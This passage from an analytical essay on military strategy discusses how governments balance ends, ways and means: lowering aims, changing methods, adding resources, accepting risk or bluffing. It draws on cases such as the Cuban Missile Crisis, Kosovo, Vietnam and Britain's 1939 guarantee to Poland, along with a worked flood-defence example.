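Mark Cancian and Chris Park described a similar mismatch in *The 2026 National Defense Strategy by the Numbers*, published by CSIS, another Washington think tank. They estimated that the Caribbean campaign was using about 38 per cent of the Navy's ships at sea, and they asked why the Pentagon needed larger budgets if it was handing so many missions to allies. They also reported outside estimates that Golden Dome, the planned missile shield, could cost from $252 billion to $3.6 trillion over two decades, depending on how ambitious it is. Nobody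 can work out the gap between goals and funding until the government decides how much the shield is supposed to stop.

Other critics disagreed about what the administration should have cut. Trachtenberg (2026), in *Parsing the New National Security Strategy*, objected that the White House had largely dropped the first Trump administration's warnings about China and Russia. The Pentagon's later document partly addresses this objection, since deterring China is its second priority. Americans for Prosperity's *2025 National Security Strategy*, from a conservative advocacy group, welcomed the narrower focus and criticised past governments for making grand promises in marginal regions and then pleading a lack of capacity.

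The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) complained that the defence strategy gave no indication of what carrying it out would require. The public version is only an unclassified summary, as KCSI's *The 2026 U.S. National Defense Strategy* points out, which may partly explain the omission. Even so, the published documents seem to shift American ends from some regions to others more than they reduce them.

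### Where lowering the aim fails

Some ends are hard to scale back because achieving only part of them is worth much less than the means it requires. If the flood town's 1,000 homes all stand on the same flat ground, a wall in front of 600 of them may protect nobody, because the water will come round the end. Similarly, a raid that freed half of the hostages in Tehran in 1980 might have left the others in more danger. In such cases the useful choices are to provide the means for the whole objective, find another way to achieve it, or abandon it.

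Opponents may also notice that a state has lowered its aims and act on it. In January 1950 Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, described a defence perimeter in the Pacific that left out South Korea. The United States had withdrawn its combat troops from the country the year before. North Korea invaded five months after the speech, with Stalin's approval. Historians disagree about how much the speech mattered, since Stalin had other reasons for confidence, including the communist victory in China. Within a week of the invasion, President Truman committed ground troops to defend South Korea. Lowering the aim had saved some money and troops, but American leaders turned out to be unwilling to abandon the country.

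A planner who keeps adjusting aims to fit resources can also end up pursuing whatever aims the resources happen to suit. War College teaching material calls this the "tail wagging the dog" and gives the Schlieffen Plan and Vietnam as examples. By 1914 the German army had prepared only one plan for a major European war, which opened with an attack on France through Belgium. When the Kaiser hoped on 1 August to fight Russia alone, his chief of staff told him the army could not improvise a different deployment. In Vietnam, American commanders had plenty of firepower and measured progress by counting enemy dead, although their political aim was a South Vietnamese government that could survive on its own.

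Strategists who scale back the ends fit the aim to the means, but they can go wrong by letting the method replace the aim. A council that protects 600 homes because it can afford no more is still trying to protect homes. It makes this mistake if it starts to judge the scheme by how many metres of wall it has built. One safeguard is to record the original objective beside each reduced version, so that later planners can see what was given up and restore it if the means grow.

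An aim that is too small for the means makes mission creep more likely. In December 1992 the United States sent about 25,000 troops to Somalia to protect food deliveries during a famine, a task well within their power. In 1993 the United Nations took over with a much wider mandate, which included disarming the militias and helping to rebuild the state, even as most of the American troops went home. After eighteen American soldiers died in a battle in Mogadishu that October, President Clinton set a date for withdrawal.

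The same thing can happen to a whole foreign policy, as it did after the Cold War, when the United States expanded its commitments until they used up its surplus of power. Governments can also be tempted to use up Lippmann's reserve, because in quiet years it looks like spare capacity. To keep a reserve, a government probably has to decide in advance which emergencies it is for, and treat any new aim as a new strategy with its own estimate of the force required. In Korea, Washington made no such estimate when the advance to the Yalu turned a war over a border into a war with China.

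## Changing the ways or adding means

A government that will not lower its aim has to find a better method or more resources. Lykke compared these options using the Carter Doctrine, the American pledge to defend the Persian Gulf. He translated the pledge into the military objectives of keeping the Strait of Hormuz open to ships and defending the main oil fields, refineries and ports. He considered a rapid deployment force that would be held in reserve and sent to the Gulf in a crisis, but doubted that the United States already had the aircraft and ships to get it there. For a strategy that had to work straight away, he thought it might be wiser to change the concept to forward defence and keep more American forces in the region.

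Forward defence would have needed less transport but more cooperation from Gulf governments, most of which did not want large American bases on their soil. The Carter and Reagan administrations mainly added means. They kept ships loaded with equipment at the Indian Ocean island of Diego Garcia, bought eight fast cargo ships, and negotiated the use of airfields and ports in Oman and elsewhere. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, American paratroopers reached Saudi Arabia within about a week, but the United States needed roughly six months to assemble the force that drove the Iraqis out. Ten years of buying had narrowed the gap but not closed it, because if Iraq's tanks had not stopped at the Saudi border in August, the paratroopers would have had very little armour to fight them with.

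### One aim and six ways

In the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, the Kennedy administration had the means for almost any way of getting the Soviet missiles out. The political scientist Graham Allison later sorted its options into six groups, and their risks were very different:

| Option | Attraction | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | No confrontation, and Soviet missiles could already reach the United States | More Soviet warheads in range, and Kennedy's public warnings would look empty |
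| Diplomatic pressure | Nobody need die | The missiles could become ready to fire during the talks |
| Secret approach to Castro | Might split Cuba from Moscow | Soviet troops, not Castro, controlled the missiles |
| Blockade | Stopped further deliveries and left the next step to the Soviet leader, Khrushchev | Did nothing about missiles already in Cuba |
| Air strike | Quick | Might miss some missiles, and would kill Soviet personnel |
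| Invasion | The surest way to remove the missiles | The likeliest to start a war with the Soviet Union |

Kennedy chose the blockade, which on its own was a poor match for his aim because it could not remove the missiles already in Cuba. He combined it with visible preparations for an invasion and with a bargain. On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. In return Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba and privately to remove American missiles from Turkey.

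In Lykke's model, an invasion of Cuba would have looked balanced, with a clear aim, a direct method and plenty of troops. Historians later learned that about 40,000 Soviet troops were on the island, several times the American estimate, and that they had nuclear weapons to use against a landing force. Kennedy's planners could not have found that danger by comparing ends, ways and means, however carefully.

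### Changing the way in mid-campaign

Strategists can also change the method after a strategy starts to go wrong. NATO began bombing Yugoslavia on 24 March 1999 to stop Serbian forces from attacking the Albanian population of Kosovo. President Clinton said at the start that he did not intend to send ground troops into the fighting, and many allied leaders expected the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milosevic, to give way within days. Instead, his forces drove more than 800,000 people out of Kosovo.

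NATO kept its aim but changed how it pursued it. Its aircraft hit more bridges, power supplies and government buildings in Serbia. The United States sent Task Force Hawk, built around 24 Apache attack helicopters, to Albania, and allied officials let it be known that they were studying a ground invasion. Milosevic accepted NATO's terms in early June, after 78 days of bombing.

War College teaching material uses Kosovo as its example of modifying ways, and lists the helicopters, the talk of an invasion and the new targets among the probable reasons Milosevic settled. The helicopters never went into combat, so they can only have worked as a threat. NATO also added means, roughly tripling its aircraft to about 1,000. Meanwhile Russia, Serbia's main diplomatic supporter, pressed Milosevic to settle. All of this happened within a few weeks, so nobody can say with much confidence which change mattered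 most. But NATO recovered from a bad start without lowering its aim, and it could hardly have done so by repeating the first week's raids.

### Beaufre's five patterns

The French general André Beaufre tried to work out which kinds of action suit which combinations of ends and means. He wrote his *Introduction to Strategy* after a run of French defeats in the Second World War, Indochina, Algeria and Suez, which he blamed on the lack of an adequate strategy (Barbosa Fett de Magalhães, 2016, *Beaufre, Hart, Clausewitz e os desafios da estratégia nacional*).

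Beaufre considered a third factor besides ends and means, which he called freedom of action. It is the room that the international situation leaves a state to act. He had seen its importance at Suez in 1956, where he commanded the French ground troops. Britain and France had enough force to take the canal, but American and Soviet pressure compelled them to give it up. His five patterns take all three factors into account:

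| Ends | Means | Action that fits | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | Large | Direct threat | Nuclear deterrence |
| Modest | Limited, with little freedom of action | Indirect pressure by political, diplomatic or economic means | Soviet use of proxies in the Cold War |
| Important | Limited, with little freedom of action | A series of steps that mix threats, pressure and limited force | Hitler's annexations before the war |
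| Important | Very weak, with great freedom of action | A long struggle at low intensity | Mao's revolutionary war |
| Important | Very large | Violent conflict that aims at quick military victory | Napoleon's campaigns |

Mao's strategy would look badly unbalanced in Lykke's stool model, because he aimed to control China and his early forces were tiny. It makes sense in Beaufre's scheme because it substitutes time and endurance for weapons. The weaker side tries to exhaust the stronger one, which takes high morale and a united population. In a strategy of violent conflict, however, time is a disadvantage. Beaufre thought that if victory did not come quickly, the situation would tend to slip out of control and force alone would no longer settle the matter.

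A planner who knows the ends and means can use the table to find a type of action worth considering. Beaufre offered the patterns as common cases, without claiming the list was complete. A method that fits a pattern can also stop working. Hitler took Austria in March 1938 without a battle and the Sudetenland that autumn by agreement. When he occupied the rest of the Czech lands in March 1939, the British government recognised the method and guaranteed Poland's independence, so his invasion of Poland brought war with Britain and France.

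### A new way is a guess about causes

Changing the way appeals to leaders because it lets them keep their aim without asking for more money. Under President Eisenhower's New Look policy, his administration relied on the threat of nuclear retaliation to deter communist attacks of every size, and cut the Army from about 1.5 million soldiers in 1953 to about 1 million in 1957. John Foster Dulles, his secretary of state, said the policy offered "more basic security at less cost".

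The saving depended on the claim that an opponent planning a small war would hold back for fear of a large one. This was plausible for a Soviet invasion of Western Europe but much less so for a guerrilla war in Asia, and in 1954 Eisenhower declined to use nuclear weapons to save the French garrison at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam. In *The Missing Element in Crafting National Strategy*, Hoffman (2020) judges that the link between cause and effect in the New Look was blurry at best and that the policy left the opponent no real say in what happened next.

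Hoffman, a researcher at the US National Defense University, calls any proposed way an "untested hypothesis" of the form "if we do this, then that will follow". He wants strategists to write it down as a theory of success that answers the question "How and why does this work?", so that colleagues can check it against history and logic before anyone acts on it. His best example is containment, the American policy towards the Soviet Union after 1947. The diplomat George Kennan argued that the Soviet system had deep internal faults and would decay if other countries stopped it from expanding. People could argue with this clear claim about causes, though they had to wait more than forty years for the result.

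The political scientist Jeffrey Meiser had already criticized Lykke's formula on similar grounds in *Ends+Ways+Means=(Bad) Strategy*. He thought it reduced strategy to allocating resources and distracted planners from what their actions would cause. In *Bringing a Method to the Strategy Madness*, Meiser (2024) argues that risk almost always comes from misunderstanding causal effects, and only sometimes from a shortage of resources. He asks strategists to draw their reasoning as a diagram with arrows, because words make it easy to hint at a cause without committing to it. He also wants them to write theories of failure, which explain how an action might have less effect than they hope, or a different one.

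Meiser's example is the American withdrawal from Afghanistan in 2021. In his account, the Biden administration assumed that leaving quickly would keep American casualties low and would not immediately destabilise the country. A theory of failure would have been that a quick exit would make the Afghan forces collapse. If officials had written that down, they could have decided in advance whether to slow the withdrawal, spend more on supporting the Afghan army or get out even faster. The example is a little too neat, because by June American intelligence analysts were already warning that the government in Kabul might fall within about six months of the withdrawal. It fell on 15 August, before the last troops had left. Officials therefore already had something like Meiser's theory of failure but were mistaken about how quickly the collapse would happen, and a diagram might not have corrected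 that mistake.

The flood town example illustrates the value of testing a hypothesis. Suppose a firm offers the council a new kind of barrier at £10,000 a home. The town's £12m would then cover all 1,000 homes with £2m left over, which more than restores the balance. But if water seeps under the barrier, it protects nobody, and the engineers put the chance of seepage at 50 per cent. On average the barrier would protect 500 homes, while the proven wall would protect 600 for the same budget. The council should prefer the untried barrier only if its chance of working is above 60 per cent.

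Suppose the council can spend £1m on a trial that will show whether the barrier works. If it works, the remaining £11m is enough to protect all 1,000 homes. If it fails, the council spends the £11m on the wall and protects 550. With the trial, the council protects 775 homes on average, more than under either plan without it.

| Plan | Homes protected on average |
|---|---|
| Untested barrier | 500 |
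| Proven wall | 600 |
| Trial first, then barrier or wall | 775 |

Hoffman quotes P. J. Maykish, an Air Force officer, as saying that war offers little or no chance to test a hypothesis before lives depend on it. Strategists can question their plans instead, and Hoffman gives a list of questions similar to one that officials used in preparing the 2018 American defence strategy. The questions include whether the method has a causal link to the aims, whether the planners have anticipated the opponent's reactions, and whether the strategy leaves them better off than the balance of power they started from.

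In Lykke's defence, his successors at the War College already ask some of this. Yarger (2006), in *Strategic Theory for the 21st Century*, the college's own primer, judges any strategy by its suitability, feasibility and acceptability. Officers usually take suitability to mean whether the action would achieve the objective, which is very close to asking for a theory of success. Feasibility is whether the means are sufficient, and acceptability is whether the result is worth the cost. But a staff can tick "suitable" without writing down why. Meiser mostly adds the requirement to write it down, though he admits that people have told him "theory of success" has itself become a buzzword in defence planning.

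Hoffman and Meiser disagree about how much of the older framework to keep. Hoffman thinks that Meiser, in correcting an obsession with means, overstates the importance of ways, which still require means. He also cites the historians Williamson Murray and Richard Hart Sinnreich, who edited a volume of case studies and concluded that failure is perhaps more likely to come from a mistaken theory of success than from overextension. That partly supports Meiser, but it is an impression from selected cases, and nobody seems to have counted how often each cause leads to failure. "Almost always" looks too strong. The Allies put off the invasion of France in 1942 because they lacked landing craft and trained divisions, which a better theory would not have supplied.

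A cheaper method also cannot restore the balance if no method of its kind can achieve the aim. The Cato Institute, a think tank that opposes most American military intervention, made this argument about President Obama's "light footprint", which replaced large ground forces with special operations troops and strikes from a distance. Its analyst thought the policy kept the old objectives of defeating terrorism and spreading democracy by force, which neither a heavy nor a light footprint would achieve. If that is right, the policy made failure cheaper, which is worth having, but left the gap between the ends and the ways as wide as before.

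### Where more means come from

Adding means has an advantage over changing the way because planners can count what they are getting. Military Strategy Magazine's *Whence Derives Predictability in Strategy* makes this argument, calling means the bedrock of prediction because only means reflect the physical limits of action. The number of ships in a fleet limits what it can do, but not whether the admiral will win.

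The main drawback of adding means is delay, because forces change far more slowly than objectives, as Lykke pointed out. In July 1940, after the fall of France, Congress voted to enlarge the US Navy by about 70 per cent. Most of the new ships did not reach the fleet until 1943 or later, so the Navy fought the first year of the Pacific war largely with what it already had. It is also easy to overestimate means that do not exist yet, whether an unbuilt fleet or the AI labour that some AI companies are counting on to do safety research.

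Reallocation is faster, but it moves the shortfall elsewhere instead of closing it. If the flood council takes the missing £8m from its road budget, it can finish the wall but will have £8m less for roads. That is a good trade if floods do more harm than potholes, which the council can judge only by looking at both budgets. During the Kosovo campaign the Pentagon faced the same choice on a larger scale. It relied on forces already near Iraq to deter Saddam Hussein, and it repositioned some units in north-east Asia and put others on shorter notice to deter North Korea. Its 1999 readiness ratings for other wars reflected the forces it had diverted.

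Allies can supply means that a state cannot buy for itself. In the Gulf War of 1991, Saudi Arabia provided the bases that Lykke's forward defence had lacked, and other governments paid about $54 billion of the war's roughly $61 billion cost. Allies usually want a say in return. In the Kosovo war, NATO's governments argued over which targets to bomb and some vetoed particular ones, which limited the ways the alliance could use the aircraft its members had supplied.

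Delay lets a strategist build up other means, but it helps only if they grow faster than the opponent's. Britain's agreement with Hitler at Munich in September 1938 delayed the war by eleven months. The Royal Air Force, which had only a handful of Spitfires at the time, used those months to equip its squadrons with modern fighters. In the same period Germany seized the Czech army's tanks, which equipped three of its ten armoured divisions for the invasion of France in 1940. Historians still argue about which side gained more.

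Public support is also one of the means, at least in a democracy. War College teaching material treats Vietnam as the classic case of a government that failed to adjust its means, because it neither called up the reserves nor built enough support for the war at home. In July 1965 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, recommended calling up about 235,000 reservists and members of the National Guard. President Johnson refused because he worried that a congressional debate about the war would endanger his domestic programmes, and that a mobilisation might alarm China and the Soviet Union. The Army expanded through the draft instead and left most of its trained reservists at home.

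Johnson's decision against a call-up spared him a quarrel in 1965, but from that quarrel he could have learned whether he had enough support for a long war before he had half a million troops in Vietnam. If Congress and the public would not accept a call-up, that support was probably already missing. This is a reason for governments to ask openly for the full means at the start, even when they could get some of them more quietly.

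### What the 2024 Commission asked for

Congress has sometimes appointed outsiders to judge whether American means match American strategy. The bipartisan Commission on the National Defense Strategy reviewed the Pentagon's 2022 strategy and reported in July 2024. It concluded that the armed forces lacked both the capabilities and the capacity to be confident of deterring and winning a war, and that American industry could not produce enough equipment and munitions for the United States and its allies. It noted that in public war games about a conflict with China, American forces used up most of their munitions in three or four weeks, and that replacing them would take years.

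The commissioners asked Congress to raise defence and other national-security spending by at least 3 to 5 per cent a year above inflation, and then to move towards a level comparable with that of the Cold War. The United States was spending about 3 per cent of its national income on defence, compared with 5 per cent or more in most Cold War years. In an economy of about $29 trillion, a return to 5 per cent would cost roughly $580 billion more each year. The commissioners accepted that this would take higher taxes and changes to entitlement spending, such as pensions and health care. They also asked for public support, saying that most Americans did not understand how serious the danger was.

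They recommended new ways along with new means. They criticised the Pentagon's slow procurement and research, asked it to build the force it would need in future instead of preserving the existing one, and wanted closer planning with allies and more use of diplomacy and economic policy.

The commissioners also enlarged the ends. The 2022 strategy planned for one major war while deterring opponents elsewhere, but they wanted a force that could, together with allies, deal with simultaneous threats in Asia, Europe and the Middle East. Some of the shortfall they reported comes from that larger aim. They argued that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea were cooperating more closely, so a war in one region would probably spread to others. A reader who thinks this unlikely will see a smaller gap and ask for less money. In 2025 Congress added about $150 billion for defence, to be spent over several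 years, but much of the equipment will take years to arrive.

### More of the wrong thing

Adding means helps when the method works but there is too little of it. Suppose the flood town raises its missing £8m and finishes the wall, but when the river rises, water comes up through the gravel underneath. The council has paid to protect 1,000 homes and protected none. A taller wall would not help, because the water would still come in under it. Modern War Institute's *Beyond Ends, Ways, and Means* makes the general point that having enough diplomats and ammunition is necessary, but what matters is what they do.

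The American war in Vietnam had this fault as well as the shortage that War College material stresses. Commanders hoped to kill enemy soldiers faster than the enemy could replace them. Roughly 200,000 North Vietnamese men reached military age each year, and Pentagon analysts found that the communist side started most of the ground fighting. It could therefore fight less often to keep its losses at a rate it could sustain. More American troops could win a larger share of the battles, but they could not make the other side fight enough of them for attrition to work.

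After the Tet Offensive of early 1968, American military leaders asked for about 206,000 more troops. Clark Clifford, the new defence secretary, asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff how many would be enough and when they would win the war, and got no firm answer. President Johnson sent about 13,500. Clifford's questions are a useful test of any request for more troops, since planners who believe in their method should be able to explain what the next 10,000 soldiers will achieve that the last 10,000 did not. If Johnson had called up the reserves in 1965, he would have had better-trained troops and perhaps a more honest debate, but the balance between losses and replacements in a war of attrition would have been the same.

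American presidents sent more troops to Afghanistan several times. President Bush sent 4,500 in September 2008, which the Congressional Research Service's *Additional Troops for Afghanistan* records as a "quiet surge", and President Obama raised the American force to about 100,000 by 2010. When the Pentagon wanted still more troops in 2017, Dempsey (2017) argued in *The Afghan Surge Trump Needs* that they could not reverse the course of the war, because only a political settlement among the main Afghan groups would end it. An American officer who had patrolled Kandahar in 2011 made a similar case in The Nation's *A US Military Officer Explains Why Another Surge in Afghanistan...*, calling another surge a bad idea because it would not change a flawed approach. President Trump sent several thousand more anyway, and the Taliban took Kabul four years later.

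Supporters of Obama's surge reply that it pushed the Taliban out of parts of the south, and that he spoiled it by announcing in advance that troops would start to leave in July 2011. In their view, the missing resource was time. They may be right that the deadline encouraged the Taliban to wait. But the Taliban also had refuge in Pakistan, and many Afghans distrusted their own government. It is hard to see how more American soldiers would have changed either.

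The Iraq surge of 2007 went better, probably because the United States changed its method as well as adding troops. It sent about 30,000 more and moved many soldiers out of large bases into the neighbourhoods they were trying to protect. Meanwhile, Sunni tribes that had fought the Americans were turning against al-Qaeda. Violence fell steeply within a year. The political scientists Stephen Biddle, Jeffrey Friedman and Jacob Shapiro compared how violence changed from place to place and concluded that neither the surge nor the tribes' change of sides would have been enough alone. American commanders hoped the lull would give Iraqi politicians time to settle their disputes, but many were still unsettled in 2014, when Islamic State captured Mosul.

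## Accepting the gap, bluffing, and choosing among the moves

Strategists can also leave a gap open. They may do so knowingly, because closing it would cost more than the danger justifies, or they may hide it and hope that no opponent finds out. John Collins, whose primer on grand strategy came close to Lykke's idea of risk, included the second choice among seven options for restoring balance. The flood town, which wants to protect 1,000 homes at £20,000 each and has £12m, could try six of them:

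| Collins's option | What it changes | In the flood town |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminate waste | Ways, means or both | Trim £1,000 a home from the building costs and protect 631 homes |
| Compress objectives | Ends | Protect 600 homes |
| Adjust strategy | Ways | Build the cheaper earth bank |
| Augment assets | Means | Raise another £8m |
| Reduce ends and increase means | Ends and means | Raise £4m and protect 800 homes |
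| Bluff | What an opponent believes | Useless against a river |
| Give up the objective | Ends | Drop the wall and help people move |

Cutting waste is the obvious place to start, since the town gives up nothing it wants, but it rarely closes a large gap. The town could afford a wall for all 1,000 homes this way only if 40 per cent of the price were waste.

Collins left accepted risk off his list, presumably because accepting a gap does nothing to balance the strategy. The US Joint Staff's manual on risk analysis lists four responses to a risk: accept, avoid, reduce or transfer. The council accepts the risk to 400 homes if it knowingly leaves them outside the wall. It avoids the risk by moving the households elsewhere, reduces it by building more wall, and transfers it by insuring the homes. Insurance does not prevent flooding, and the U.S. Coast Guard's risk management instructions, *Encl.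 (1) to COMDTINST 3500.3*, likewise define transfer as shifting a loss to someone else without making it less likely or less severe.

Neils Abderhalden, the Air Force officer who criticised the manual's probability bands in The Strategy Bridge, thinks the four responses are only two. He argues that nobody can destroy risk, and that avoiding or reducing it only moves it to partners, to opponents or to one's own future, as when a government buys a weapon and turns a military danger into an economic one. This goes too far, because sending twelve helicopters to Tehran in 1980 instead of eight would have raised the chance of having six in working order from 68 to 99 per cent, and the price of four more helicopters is not a danger of the same size. But he is right that officials should ask where a risk has gone after they have dealt with it.

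### "Moderate" and "high" in 1999

In the 1990s American strategy called for forces that could win two major wars at nearly the same time. From March to June 1999 many of those forces were busy with Kosovo. In May William Cohen, the defence secretary, told senators that the campaign was roughly a major war, which made three, and that "we didn't plan for this", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Verbatim Special*.

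The Pentagon review that rated the risk in a Korean war "moderate" that spring also rated the risk in a second major war "high". In October General Hugh Shelton, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave the Senate the same ratings for a first and a second war. According to Kozaryn (1999), *Shelton, Chiefs to SASC*, he too expected a slower and bloodier victory, and he also warned of lost territory. *Readiness on Upswing, Continuing Effort Needed* summarises a readiness report from the following year, which stated that the ratings reflected whether forces could meet the regional commanders' timetables, not whether they could win.

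So "high" meant a high risk of arriving late, which a senator could easily have taken for a high risk of defeat. The scale also had no rating above "high". According to Government Executive's *Readiness myths* (1998), the Joint Chiefs had already raised the risk of fighting two wars from moderate to high in September 1998, six months before the bombing of Yugoslavia began. The second war therefore rated "high" before, during and after Kosovo. Yet Cohen and Shelton (1999), in *Kosovo After-Action Review*, acknowledged that the armed forces could not have continued the campaign while staying ready for two major wars. If those wars had broken out, they planned to pull out of Kosovo and send the forces to fight them.

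If North Korea had attacked, South Korean civilians and the troops already there would have suffered from this gap before the officials who accepted it. Units at home also carried part of the burden. At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing on the forces that stayed behind, a member noted that nearly 40 per cent of the Air Force was reportedly involved at the peak of the campaign, and feared that the lower readiness of the rest had magnified the risk. The services also shifted some of the risk to later years. The Army's chief of staff told the Senate that to keep troops ready in the near term, the Army had "accepted risk for several years in other areas", and the Marine Corps put off $3.6 billion of new ground equipment that year, as Kozaryn reports.

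It is less clear whether Congress had accepted the risk. At another U.S. House hearing, a member complained that the readiness reports the Pentagon sent to Congress did not match its internal ones. If that was true, the Pentagon had accepted the risk on behalf of legislators who did not know how large it was.

Neither Iraq nor North Korea made any significant threatening move during the campaign, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The NATO Way of War* (1999). The extra units the Pentagon put on alert in Asia may have helped, or North Korea may never have intended to attack. Government Executive's *The myth of the hollow force* (1998) similarly defends the whole decade, describing the decline in readiness as partly a calculated risk by planners who correctly predicted that no major threat would soon follow the Soviet collapse. A good outcome is only weak evidence that they judged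 the odds well, because an unlikely threat usually does not appear, whether or not it was wise to accept the risk.

### Britain's guarantee to Poland

Cohen had described the American gap in public, so nobody could call it a bluff. Britain came closer to bluffing in 1939. On 31 March, two weeks after German troops entered Prague, Neville Chamberlain told the House of Commons that the British government would lend Poland "all support in their power" if any action clearly threatened Polish independence and the Poles felt they had to resist. France made the same promise. Chamberlain had guaranteed Poland's independence but not its borders, which left room for a deal over Danzig, the largely German port that Hitler wanted.

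Britain could do very little to protect Poland. It had no land route there, the Germans could close the Baltic to its navy, and its army could send only a few divisions to France. British and French staff officers who met that spring concluded that Poland's fate would depend on the outcome of the whole war, not on early relief. When the Poles asked for a loan of about £60m, Britain gave them £8m in export credits. Only the Soviet army could have closed the gap quickly, and David Lloyd George, the former prime minister, warned MPs within days that a guarantee without Soviet help was a trap. British and French talks in Moscow produced no agreement, and on 23 August Stalin signed a pact with Hitler.

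The guarantee did have some effect. On 25 August, Britain turned it into a formal treaty and Hitler heard that Italy was not ready to fight. He called off the invasion he had ordered for the next morning, then went ahead on 1 September. Britain and France declared war two days later, but British bombers mostly dropped leaflets over Germany, and French troops advanced about 8 km into the Saar and stopped. Soviet troops invaded Poland from the east on 17 September. When the last large Polish unit surrendered on 6 October, Britain had about four divisions in France.

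Britain meant its threat to go to war, but its promise to protect Poland was at least half a bluff. The Poles had more reason than Hitler to feel deceived, since he could count British divisions. He doubted that Britain would fight at all. On 22 August he told his generals that his enemies were "little worms" whom he had seen at Munich, where they had given way over Czechoslovakia the year before. The political scientist Daryl Press, who studied German decisions in these years, argues that Hitler and his generals judged British and French threats mainly by the military balance and much less by past retreats. If Press is right, Britain's military weakness did more than Munich to undermine the guarantee, and a firmer reputation would not have made up for its lack of divisions.

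Defenders of the guarantee can reasonably say that Chamberlain meant to warn Hitler, truthfully, that his next conquest would bring a general war. On this view the promise failed as a deterrent, though it did stop Hitler from making further conquests without a war. But Poland lost nearly six million citizens in the war and came out of it under Soviet control, so Britain fought a world war without securing the independence it had promised.

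### Living with more risk

In late 2016 the United States faced a milder version of Chamberlain's problem, according to *The Crisis of American Military Primacy and the Search for Strategic Solvency* (Brands and Edelman, 2016). American defence spending had fallen from $768 billion in 2010 to $595 billion in 2015, adjusted for inflation, while Russia and China rearmed. Hal Brands, a historian, and Eric Edelman, the Pentagon's head of policy under President George W. Bush, feared that the United States was drifting into a "strategy of bluff". They borrowed Lippmann's idea of solvency and set out three ways to recover it: reduce commitments, live with greater risk, or expand the armed forces.

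They thought it would be hard to reduce commitments safely. Britain had done so from the late nineteenth century by handing duties to Japan and the United States, but in 2016 no friendly power was strong enough to take over from the Americans. It is also difficult to withdraw one promise without casting doubt on others. The Baltic states belong to NATO, so dropping them would make other members doubt the alliance, and dropping Taiwan might lead Japan, South Korea and the Philippines to expect the same treatment.

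Washington could live with greater risk in two ways. It could bet that nobody would test its weakest commitments, or it could threaten to escalate, with nuclear weapons or cyberattacks, instead of paying for larger forces. Brands and Edelman took both options seriously because both had worked before. When the United States joined NATO in 1949, it could not have stopped a Soviet invasion of Western Europe, and President Truman gambled that Stalin would not risk a world war. In the 1950s President Eisenhower relied on nuclear threats to save money. But Brands and Edelman doubted that nuclear threats would still be believed now that Russia and China could both retaliate against American cities, and they noted that the United States is more vulnerable to cyberattack than either rival.

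Truman's bet resembled Chamberlain's, since neither man could defend what he had guaranteed. But when Truman's secretary of state, Dean Acheson, signed the treaty in April 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs. The Soviet Union tested its first that August. In 1951 Truman used the time the gamble had given him to narrow the gap, sending four more divisions to Europe.

A bluff that is sensible for a year can be foolish for a decade. Suppose that withdrawing a promise would do a government 20 units of harm, and having it fail in a war would do 100. Keeping the empty promise is the better choice as long as the chance of a test is below 20 per cent. If that chance is 5 per cent a year, and the years are independent, it reaches 19 per cent after four years, 23 per cent after five and 40 per cent after ten. The real risk probably grows faster, because allies and opponents gradually notice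 the shortage, which is one reason Brands and Edelman thought a bluff might work only "for a while".

Brands and Edelman recommended the third option, a build-up on the scale of the Carter and Reagan years, when real defence spending rose by about half. One proposal they cited would have added $430 billion over five years, and another $1.3 trillion over ten. They argued that the country could afford it, since it had spent over 12 per cent of its national income on defence at the height of the Cold War. Their case depends on keeping the aim of military primacy, and a more modest aim would leave a smaller gap. A build-up would also take years, and the United States would have to live with greater risk until it was finished. They acknowledged that governments can mix the options, and a government that chooses to add means is probably also choosing to accept a gap, or to bluff, until the build-up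 is complete.

### Comparing the moves

The moves differ in how fast they work, what they cost, whether leaders can undo them, who controls them, and whether an opponent can see them.

| Move | Speed | Main cost | Can leaders undo it? | Who controls it | Can an opponent see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the ends | Immediate | Whatever the old aim protected | In words, but others may not believe them | Political leaders | Yes, if they announce it |
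| Change the ways | Days to months | The new method may fail | Usually | Commanders, within political limits | Often only once it starts |
| Add means | Usually years | Money, or a shortage elsewhere | Partly, since the money is gone | Legislatures and allies | Mostly |
| Accept the gap | Immediate | None until the danger arrives | Yes, until then | Senior officials, though others may bear the loss | If officials publish it |
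| Bluff | Immediate | Little, unless someone tests it | Only by admitting weakness | Political leaders | Not if it works |

The time available limits which moves a government can make. If it faces a war next month, it cannot build a fleet, so it has to change its aim or its method, accept the risk, or move forces from somewhere else. With ten years to prepare, it can make most of the moves in the table, and bluffing looks like a much worse choice.

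Visibility helps some moves and harms others. Leaders want an opponent to notice new forces, but the opponent may then attack before those forces are ready. When Congress voted in 1940 for a much larger Navy, Japanese admirals could see that their fleet would never again compare so well with the American one, which gave them a reason to fight in 1941. Openly accepting a gap is also dangerous. *One War Is Not Enough* (2020) argues that the later American decision to plan for one great-power war could tempt a second opponent to attack while the United States was fighting the first. Abderhalden adds that once commanders label some risks unacceptable, an opponent knows which risks they will not take.

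Secrecy is a poor answer to this, because it also hides the gap from the people who would have to pay to close it or would suffer if it stayed open. It has no benefit in the flood town, where the river can't exploit the gap and the owners of the 400 unprotected homes could use the warning to buy insurance or move. In a dispute with another state, officials can brief legislators in private, though it is easier to understate the gap in private briefings.

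Who controls the ends, ways and means probably affects the choice more than planners would like. Under *Joint Doctrine Note 1-18* (2018), American political leaders decide on the end and military strategists develop options for reaching it. When the risk is unacceptable, the ends must be changed, reduced or postponed, but a staff officer cannot order any of these. Congress controls the money. The officer can rewrite the plan quickly, without asking anyone to give something up. Planners who control only the ways will therefore tend to change the ways, even when the problem is the aim or the budget.

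This is an inference from how authority is divided, not a study's finding, and some evidence goes against it. MacArthur in Korea and the American commanders in Vietnam asked loudly for more means. Political leaders also limit the ways, as President Clinton did when he said he did not intend to send ground troops into Kosovo. The tendency may be strongest among junior staffs, who have less standing to complain. A researcher could test it by comparing successive drafts of war plans that had too few forces and counting how often the staff asked for more, proposed a smaller aim or changed the method.

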